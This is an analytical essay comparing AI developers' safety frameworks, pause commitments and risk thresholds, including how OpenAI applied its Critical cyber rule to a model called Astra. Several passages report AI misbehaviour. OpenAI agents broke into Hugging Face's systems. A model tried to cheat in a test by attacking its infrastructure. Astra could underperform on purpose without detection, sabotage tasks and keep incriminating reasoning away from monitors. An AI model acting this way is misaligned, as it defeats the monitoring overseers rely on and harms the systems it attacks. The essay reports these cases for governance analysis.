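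In an assessment published the day before, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies to a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Counting expected doublings makes the threshold more protective, since benchmark results reflect research that is already finished, but it also makes the decision harder to check. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models Anthropic has in mind, and METR could not publish the forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them.

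On the eve of the listing, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Swedish site does not name the part, but it was almost certainly the provision on automated AI research, the threshold in the filing of 10 November. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article based on Gizmodo's reporting, also links the activated measures to that threshold.

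The provision commits Anthropic to security research and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but does not require it to pause. It also commits the company to what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models.

Basing the decision on future models may also limit which duties apply. An outside review of a Risk Report is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the threshold. Anthropic has said that Mythos 5.2 is not past it, so declaring the threshold met does not by itself make the review compulsory. The promise to delay if Anthropic is in the lead is broader, because it also covers a highly capable model that the company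 will develop "imminently".

#### The policy in force and the voluntary steps

Version 3.4 was still the latest in mid-November 2026. Anthropic told investors it was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. McCandlish had also promised a report on where the company stood relative to its policy.

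Anthropic has gone further than the policy requires by delaying the training of its next model. The delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

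In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's recent actions as steps the company hopes "to formalize over time". Until Anthropic's policy includes the delay and the 14-day wait before using new models for research, the company can end either one without revising the text, and the log will show no relaxation.

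## Checking the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

OpenAI has rewritten its safety framework less often than Anthropic has. It published one version in December 2023 and another in April 2025. It was still using the second in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra became the first model it placed at the framework's highest level for cyberattacks, which meant applying a rule it had not finished writing.

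### OpenAI's framework in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. Each had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI would test a model without safeguards and then with them. It could release the model only if the second score was medium or below, and continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

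In April 2025 OpenAI removed the low and medium levels from its framework, explaining that they had played no part in its practical work. Medium had been the highest level allowed for release, so the change also removed that limit. OpenAI also stopped repeating the danger tests on models with safeguards in place, calling that approach flawed. This criticism was reasonable, because refusals lower a model's score on such tests without removing the skill. OpenAI now examines each safeguard separately, which is more thorough but doesn't produce a score that outsiders can compare with a limit.

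For each of the main changes, the table shows whether something that breached the old text would pass the new one, which is the first of the five questions.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Must score medium or below with safeguards | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Unclear, because judgement replaces a ceiling |
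| Critical level for cyberattacks, first definition | Exploits "across all software projects" | Exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tighter |
| Model that lets anyone make a known biological or chemical weapon | Critical | High | Looser |
| Model that can copy itself and survive on its own | Critical | Under study, no threshold | Looser |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Four levels | Under study, no threshold | Looser |
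| Persuasion | Four levels | Outside the framework | Looser |
| Outside checks on test results | Independent audits | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | Looser |

OpenAI did not list the changes to the cyber and weapons definitions among the key changes in its log, so a reader has to compare the two texts to find them.

The 2025 version also improved the framework by giving AI self-improvement its own category, requiring written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and setting out five criteria for deciding which risks to track. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

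OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit these criteria, and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI could not have released a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" until safeguards had lowered its risk rating to medium. OpenAI had used a highly persuasive model as its first example of how the framework would work. Since April 2025, persuasive ability has triggered no requirements under the framework, although OpenAI still bans political campaigning with its products and investigates influence operations.

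The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that society could not respond adequately to a model at the old critical level, which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. This objection is strong for that level but weaker for the lower ones, where disclosure rules and media literacy might help.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). Its risk tiers bring back harmful manipulation, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, so anyone checking the company's commitments now has to read both.

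### What OpenAI required at the Critical level

Under the 2025 text, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a broad goal.

At this level, OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The safeguards then had to sufficiently minimise the risk both during development and after release. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level.

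OpenAI could end the halt by writing a standard, but it had not settled how strict the standard must be, who would approve it or whether the public would see it. For the High level, it had already listed the security practices it required, including strict limits on access to models and regular outside audits. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had listed the response to Critical capabilities among the things OpenAI had not yet figured out.

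### How OpenAI applied the rule to Astra

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Reported that some training and testing of Astra met the new controls, while much other work and its largest planned training run stayed on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
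| 1 September | Placed Astra at Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cyber functions restricted |

#### Whether Astra crossed the threshold

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws. Since those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

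OpenAI took the cautious reading and concluded that the evidence as a whole met the threshold, although one browser and one operating system may not seem like "many" systems. The 2025 change of wording made this conclusion easier to reach, because nobody could have shown that Astra was able to exploit "all software projects". The second definition of Critical did not change.

#### Whether OpenAI halted development

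OpenAI paused only the development work on Astra that fell short of its new controls, as it announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described those controls, which included stronger isolation from the internet and a monitoring system that alerts staff. Staff are expected to pause a suspicious activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Neither announcement contains a Critical standard under that name.

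The wording gives OpenAI a defence. The halt applied to models at Critical, and OpenAI did not classify Astra as Critical until 1 September. That day it also said that safeguards at this level must robustly prevent malicious users from developing new attacks on hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. OpenAI could call these requirements a specified standard.

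This defence leaves the rule with little force, because OpenAI decides when "we cannot rule it out" becomes "the model is at Critical" and can continue development in the meantime. Nearly four weeks passed between the two statements about Astra. A rule that treated the threshold as crossed until the developer had ruled that out would have triggered the halt on 7 August.

The two requirements also lack a pass mark. Under the framework, OpenAI must choose how to measure each safeguard and how effective it has to be. In the company's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and separate filters provide further protection. But OpenAI did not say what result it required, so readers can't tell whether 85% would have delayed the release.

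#### What OpenAI knew about the safeguards

OpenAI also built a test around the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, provided that it did not recognise the test.

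OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes complete acts of sabotage. OpenAI says that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. The findings are still a reason for caution because OpenAI relies on monitors that read the model's reasoning as a second line of defence if Astra's training fails.

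Outsiders had little time to question any of this before the release. On 1 September, OpenAI declined to give a specific date for making Astra broadly available, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released the model two days later.

#### Met, reread or changed

OpenAI kept the threshold and openly declared that Astra had crossed it, but relaxed the consequence by reinterpreting it. It had promised to halt development until it had specified a standard. In practice, it paused only work that did not meet the controls it was strengthening at the time, so work continued that a plain reading of the text would have stopped. OpenAI had also forecast that it would update the framework first, but it did not.

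OpenAI did show restraint when it reinterpreted the rule. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, added much heavier monitoring, and limited the most dangerous functions to a small group of testers, with other defenders to get access later. A company that wanted to avoid the rule could more easily have reported that Astra was still at High.

It is hard to say whether the 2023 rules would have allowed the release. OpenAI would have had to compare the safeguarded Astra's score with a ceiling and show that it was no higher than medium. A model at that level might more than double a hacker's speed at key tasks but could not attack hardened targets on its own. The rules accepted limiting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard, so a restricted release might have passed.

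### OpenAI's practice since Astra

In August OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, a change that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be in place before the company continues any training run that uses reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. OpenAI hoped to develop this documentation into full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. It was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

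OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. By that date, eleven weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of its framework.

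OpenAI's practice is therefore stricter than its written rules in several respects. The company can end these stricter practices without changing its framework, just as Anthropic can end its voluntary delays. OpenAI also describes its oversight loosely. Under the 2025 framework, the internal Safety Advisory Group assesses every covered release, but the November account says only that decisions "may be reviewed" with the group.

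Outsiders may soon learn more about OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI had agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its models and systems. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. OpenAI's records may become evidence in court, and differences between what the company wrote and what it did could matter more there than they have so far.

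### Google DeepMind's recommended security levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended a security level for each one to prevent the theft of model weights. It addressed these recommendations to the whole field and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did.

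The reasoning is sound. If several companies have equally dangerous models, thieves will go to the one with the weakest security, so one company's effort protects the public much less than a joint effort would. But the security levels are only recommendations, so Google would not breach its framework by missing them. If a Google model reached a critical level before the recommended security was ready, the company could point to rivals that had not met the recommendation either. The framework would still look demanding because the recommended levels would remain in the text.

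A drafter could separate the two functions by setting a minimum level of security that the company will maintain regardless of what its competitors do, and a higher level that it will adopt once named competitors do. Outsiders could then hold the company to the minimum.

Google DeepMind has since added a threshold to its main framework for harmful manipulation, a risk that OpenAI removed from its own.

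### Limits with a number in them

xAI's limits, fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions answered and a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2, are easier to check than anything in Google's or OpenAI's frameworks. They still leave room for chance. Suppose a model answers 9 questions on a 200-question test, or 4.5%. It passes, but the 95% range for its true rate runs from about 2% to 8%, so a second test of equal difficulty might fail it. xAI would remove this problem by requiring the whole range to be below 5%.

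Outsiders can run MASK, the public honesty test, on any xAI model they can use and see whether the model is under the limit. The biology and chemistry limit depends on a test that xAI helped to build, so outsiders need access to the questions to check it. xAI can also train a model on material similar to either test until the model passes.

Magic's limit is a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws. It is closer to the harm but harder to measure, because someone would have to pay experts to look for flaws with and without the model and compare the costs. Astra, which found unknown flaws in a hardened browser on its own, would plausibly exceed the limit, but Magic's policy does not apply to OpenAI.

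According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. It would base them on perplexity, a numerical measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. Companies could adjust the limits as safety techniques improve, and a company whose model was about to pass one would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards.

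A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. The measure depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats it as one token and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/4 and has a perplexity of 4. The second model scores far better, although both predicted the word equally well. Developers can correct for this by measuring per character, but they would also need to test on the same text.

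OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures came from its internal code, which outsiders can't verify. OpenAI wants the criteria at the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the model, which was harder with Astra than with its predecessor.

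### The SaferAI study

Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, studied twelve frameworks. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they gave a score, quoted the relevant text and suggested an improvement. They weighted the criteria and grouped them into four areas. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

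| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%. A typical company could triple its score by adopting commitments that at least one competitor has already made, which weakens the excuse that better commitments are impractical. The highest score a company could reach this way is lowest for risk analysis, so companies have less to copy from each other there.

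Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, their term for a risk threshold. They found that companies often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. xAI's numerical limits are precise, but they don't specify an acceptable probability of disaster. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can infer the risk a company accepts only from the safeguards it chooses, and they have no fixed point from which to measure a later weakening.

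Stelling and colleagues want companies to derive paired thresholds from this tolerance, one for the danger and one for the safeguard. If a model reaches the danger threshold, the safeguard must reach its own threshold, and if the safeguard can't, the company must pause. For Astra, OpenAI had published the danger threshold but not the safeguard threshold.

Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality, and another team might score the same sentence differently. The benchmark also follows an earlier framework that Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, wrote with others. The published quotations partly make up for this, because readers who disagree with a score can check the text behind it.

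### Whether developers copy one another

After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. OpenAI's record does not support this so far. It did not loosen the text of its Preparedness Framework in the following months, and in August it announced that it would go beyond the framework. OpenAI did read the halt rule leniently six months after Anthropic's change, but there was an obvious separate cause: Astra was the first model the rule applied to.

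Some loosening also came before Anthropic's 2026 change, so that change cannot explain it. Google DeepMind made its security recommendations depend on what others did in February 2025, and OpenAI added its provision for adjusting safeguards to match a rival's behaviour two months later. Stelling and colleagues had already found commitments that weakened over time without clear justification. If these clauses followed an example, it was METR's model wording of 2023 or Anthropic's footnote of October 2024.

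A developer that changes its framework after another developer does may have other reasons for the change. For example, six months after Anthropic downgraded its self-copying trigger, OpenAI moved the same ability from its critical level to its list of subjects for research. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic, but both companies were also testing similar models and reading the same research, and OpenAI's stated reason was that its account of the threat was not mature enough. There are too few leading developers to settle the question statistically.

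A company's own acknowledgement is better evidence of influence than the dates are. In footnotes to the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for tracking risks. The clearest documented cases of influence therefore involve companies adopting new procedures rather than dropping old promises. That may partly reflect what companies are willing to admit, since a developer has little reason to cite a competitor's weaker rule as its model.

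TechCrunch, as cited by InfoCom, reported that OpenAI published its proposal for shared limits a few hours after Amodei published his plan for a law to pace AI development. OpenAI had probably prepared the proposal already, since a few hours is very little time to write one. Amodei's announcement may have affected when OpenAI published the proposal, but it is unlikely to have determined the content.

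## Deciding what to do when a threshold cannot be met

A company or government that can't meet its threshold has four main choices. It can stop the activity until it can, keep the threshold but invoke an exception, lower the threshold, or replace it with public goals and disclosure. Anthropic chose the last option in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause, and people inside and outside the company argued about that decision at length.

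### The four choices

#### Stopping

A safety threshold is meant for cases where the safeguards aren't ready, so its wording calls for stopping. A dangerous model doesn't become less dangerous because it is hard to safeguard, and the people it might harm never agreed to accept more risk for that reason.

Institutions that commit to stopping at a threshold tend to abandon the commitment once they have to face the consequences. In 1990, for example, Congress replaced its automatic spending cuts when they were about to remove roughly a third of the affected budgets. An institution can also avoid stopping by never admitting that it has reached the threshold.

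A company that stops alone may leave AI development to less careful companies. In a passage that Shapero (2026) quotes, Anthropic added that responsible developers "would lose their ability to do safety research" if they paused while others went ahead.

One option is for a developer to pause only if others do. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic backed a pause on the condition that several well-resourced developers near the frontier, in more than one country, also agreed to it. The weakness is that a single developer's refusal releases all the others from the pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept".

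Pachocki's proposal for common limits has the same structure. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it might apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

#### Invoking an exception

An exception keeps the old standard in the text, so it suits a temporary shock. If the cause is lasting, the holder has to keep renewing the exception, and readers eventually stop taking the standard seriously.

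#### Replacing the threshold

Public goals let staff work on things they can finish and let outsiders see what the company plans to do. The company also stops promising things it doesn't intend to do.

The most common failure is that missing a goal has no consequences. As GovAI noted, Anthropic says only that falling short would "reflect poorly". Disclosure has a similar weakness. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for going ahead but also decides what counts as one.

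#### Lowering the threshold

A lower threshold can still bind. If governments ignore a rule that requires debt to fall by 3.75 points a year but obey one that requires a single point, the looser rule reduces debt more. The danger is that the threshold starts being adjusted to match the performance of those it is meant to constrain, as the US deficit ceilings were in 1987.

An institution bound by a threshold can also combine these choices. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause but kept its ASL-3 protections as a firm commitment, so outsiders can still hold it to a minimum standard.

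### Karnofsky's case for replacing the promise to pause

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before Anthropic made it. He later wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of its models crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Anthropic had said little about what it would do then, but people generally understood that it would have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time except to pause development, possibly for years, or restrict the models so much that the effect would be similar.

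#### The effect of a very costly consequence

His first concern was the pressure this prospect put on the people assessing the models. If they found that a model had crossed a threshold, the company would suffer badly, and he thought the public would gain little.

Some of this effect would appear even if nobody were biased. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *H* the net benefit of acting if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when:

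*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that *H* is 10. If the consequence is some extra testing and *C* is 1, a company should act once it thinks there is a 9% chance of danger. If the consequence is a long pause and *C* is 90, it should wait until it is 90% sure. A careful company would therefore want far more evidence before accepting a long pause than before accepting extra testing, and self-interest would lead it to demand even more.

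Anthropic's behaviour fits this account. Crossing the threshold for automating entry-level research would have required only a written case about misalignment risk. Anthropic had also committed to a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it found that the model had crossed the threshold. In November 2026 it declared its threshold for automated AI research met, but only after removing the implied duty to pause. That declaration would have been much harder to make under the old policy.

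#### Goals that staff can reach

Karnofsky also argues that people don't work well towards a goal they can't reach. Anthropic's filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons were difficult to build, but the company could see how to build them. The public commitment helped to coordinate teams that had different managers and priorities.

When preparing for the next level, however, staff could either try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make small security improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky says he runs five kilometres faster when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record, and he wants commitments to be "ambitious but achievable" for the same reason.

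A company that sets its goals this way no longer bases them on an acceptable level of risk. Karnofsky acknowledges this and doesn't think the two methods are compatible. He also doesn't believe voluntary policies of either kind can keep the risk low, and he agrees that society can't leave the matter to companies.

#### What rivals would do during a pause

Karnofsky thinks that if one company paused alone, some companies close behind the leaders would treat the pause as an opportunity. The company that paused would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible person to propose a draw, so a developer that falls behind may also lose influence over regulation.

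He can imagine circumstances in which pausing alone would be the best way to raise the alarm, but he has little confidence that anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

### The replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, objected that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He argued that a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. In his view, they should have told people that the policy described current intentions and that the company reserved the right to change it. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

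Karnofsky replied that the revision took a year of effort, so Anthropic could hardly make one at any time. He had also described such policies as provisional well before the change. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compared if-then commitments to a minimum viable product, a basic first version that a company releases in order to improve it. He expected companies to revise their commitments, and suggested that critics look at how often they did so and whether they eventually resolved their main open questions.

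Both accounts can be true, because Karnofsky described the policy as a draft while other employees described it as a promise. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the confusion. By his own test, the company has revised its policy often, but it dropped the promise to pause before it had worked out what protection the higher levels required.

Other critics said that people had relied on the promise, some of them in making career decisions. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. The shortage of examples doesn't settle whether people relied on the promise, because someone who took a job partly because of a public promise would have no reason to record it. A company can reduce this harm by giving notice before it withdraws a promise, but Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

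The pressure Karnofsky describes is also a reason to use outside judges. But as the formula shows, an outsider who weighed the same downsides would still want more evidence before ordering a long pause. The solution is to have an evaluator report the probability that a model is dangerous, without considering what would be done about it, and to leave that decision to the board or a regulator.

Another critic argued that what leading developers say in public helps determine political support, so low support was not simply a fact to which Anthropic had to adapt. Events in the following months partly support this view. By late November, Amodei was asking for a law that could block models, Pachocki wanted common limits, and the Democrats had won midterm elections that Bloomberg expected to bring more scrutiny of AI companies. President Trump still opposed broad restrictions, but the political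 conditions behind the February decision had begun to change within a year.

#### GovAI's judgement and the risk of imitation

Whether the revision was an improvement depends on what it is compared with. It gives less protection than a promise Anthropic would have kept, but GovAI on balance preferred it to a promise the company would have broken. The choice between the revision and the old policy's escape clause is less clear-cut, because that clause at least kept a higher standard in the text.

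GovAI's worry about imitation depends on how practices spread between companies, and Amodei has described one way. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, according to his essay, which Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Amodei is right, the promise to pause helped Anthropic recruit and put pressure on rivals, and Anthropic lost that pressure when it dropped the promise. Mowshowitz doubts that the method achieves enough, because he considers even Anthropic's practices inadequate.

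### Whether Anthropic met its attainable goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap allows a first test of Karnofsky's approach. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the original wording of every goal the company has closed, and the current Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) includes a log of changes. The February 2026 version appears to have had eight goals, since the log doesn't record any of the eight as later additions.

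| Goal | Original target date | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April; both "broadly achieved" by 30 September |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Marked as fulfilled on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
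| Build an automated system for finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Log and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make broad security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

Of the five goals that have closed, Anthropic counts four as completed and retired one. It changed two of the five before they closed. It postponed the work on extreme security from May to September. It also changed the terms of its promise to update the public version of Claude's Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it said the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the changed text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it slightly relaxed the goal, because a delay that would have breached the old wording could comply with the new wording.

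Completing four of five goals is a good record, but three of those four originally required Anthropic only to write a report, start some projects or publish proposals. The jailbreak system was the only completed goal from February that required a measurable technical result. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, but the system did in one or two days what had taken outside participants weeks or months. This is the best evidence in the Roadmap that goals can be both ambitious and achievable. However, the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the published comparison covers only filters for biological weapons.

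Anthropic had high confidence in the parts of the Constitution goal that did not depend on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Testing its arguments for the models' safety seems to be one of those parts, yet Anthropic did this less thoroughly than planned. Developers can miss an achievable goal because they give other work priority.

Anthropic sets the goals, grades the results, and decides when to retire a goal and when a public goal would be useful. After completing the data retention report, it started a major project on the subject but set no new dated goal, because it thought other internal processes would provide enough pressure.

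Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the goal for broad security improvements isn't due until July 2027. The Roadmap therefore allows the models to become that capable before the company finishes improving its security. Under the old policy, such a gap would have implied a pause.

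### Whether developers stop without a fixed threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026 when no written rule clearly forced them to.

| Decision | Stated or reported reason | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra and holds its largest planned training run (August) | It could not rule out Critical cyber abilities and wanted stronger controls | Unclear; OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical |
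| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor (September) | The model did worse in safety tests | None reported |
| Anthropic moves pre-training of its next model from November to January | To improve security and alignment | No |

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites the *Wall Street Journal* for the reason GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved.

Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

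These decisions show that developers will sometimes accept delays that no threshold requires, which counts against the view that only a binding promise can make a company stop. They are also consistent with Karnofsky's February prediction that no frontier company would slow down significantly and unilaterally because of a safety framework, since Anthropic slowed down without its framework requiring it.

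The delays were short compared with the pause that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead over China, while a two-year pause would be two to four times as long as the lead. The 2026 record is therefore little evidence of whether a company would stop if stopping meant losing its position.

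Investors did not punish Anthropic either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches pointed out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The company also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches observed that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. Some evidence supports the company's account, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October registration statement that it had chosen to delay pre-training by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But the company still decides when its security and alignment are good enough to proceed. Amodei has called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" and said that Anthropic would stop if it came to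 believe it couldn't build AI safely, but he didn't say what evidence would convince him.

The public also hears mostly about the times a company stopped. If managers considered a delay ten times and went ahead nine times, outsiders might learn only about the one time they stopped. A fixed threshold sets in advance when a company should consider stopping, so outsiders can also count the times it went ahead.

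### A procedure for the decision

#### 1. Establish why the holder can't meet the threshold

There are three possible reasons, and each calls for different evidence and a different response.

| Reason | Evidence to ask for | Suitable response | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how | Independent specialists' findings and the results of a serious attempt | Stop, or keep a firm minimum and fund research if the remaining risk is acceptable | A working prototype or help from a government |
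| There isn't enough time | The rate of progress so far | A new date with interim steps, or a short exception | Progress that is much faster or slower than forecast |
| The holder won't accept the cost | An estimate of the cost and who would bear it | Stop, or openly lower or replace the threshold | A law, an agreement with rivals or a larger lead |

Most of Anthropic's higher requirements belonged in the last row. Karnofsky believed the company could meet them only by pausing or severely restricting its models, and he thought it shouldn't do either. An accurate announcement would therefore state that the company could comply by pausing but has decided not to, instead of calling compliance impossible.

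Holders should also make a serious attempt to meet a threshold before they claim that nobody knows how. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. Running some models in isolation is much easier than moving the whole company onto isolated networks, but after five months of work Anthropic was planning to do part of what it had doubted was feasible.

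#### 2. Write down what would reverse the decision

Before relaxing a threshold, the holder should state what would make it reconsider and set a date for checking. Anthropic's reasons for its February change included competitors that wouldn't pause and weak political support for regulation. It could have promised to reconsider the pause if two leading rivals endorsed common limits, or if Congress began work on a law to block dangerous models. Without such conditions, a relaxation tends to outlast the circumstances that justified it.

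#### 3. Keep as much of the threshold as possible

A company that can't yet protect a model from the most capable states may still be able to protect it from criminal groups. It should keep protection against criminal groups as a firm requirement and relax only the requirements for stronger attackers. If a model crosses the old threshold, the company should still say so, even if it no longer has to pause.

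Some thresholds should have no substitute. If a company's own best estimate is that going ahead carries an unacceptable chance of mass deaths, better disclosure doesn't make the decision acceptable. The only remaining argument for going ahead is that stopping would be more dangerous, and someone outside the company should test that claim.

#### 4. Publish the decision in a form that others can check

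The announcement should contain:

- the old wording and the new wording, side by side
- how far the holder was from meeting the threshold
- the reason it could not or would not meet it, in the terms of the table
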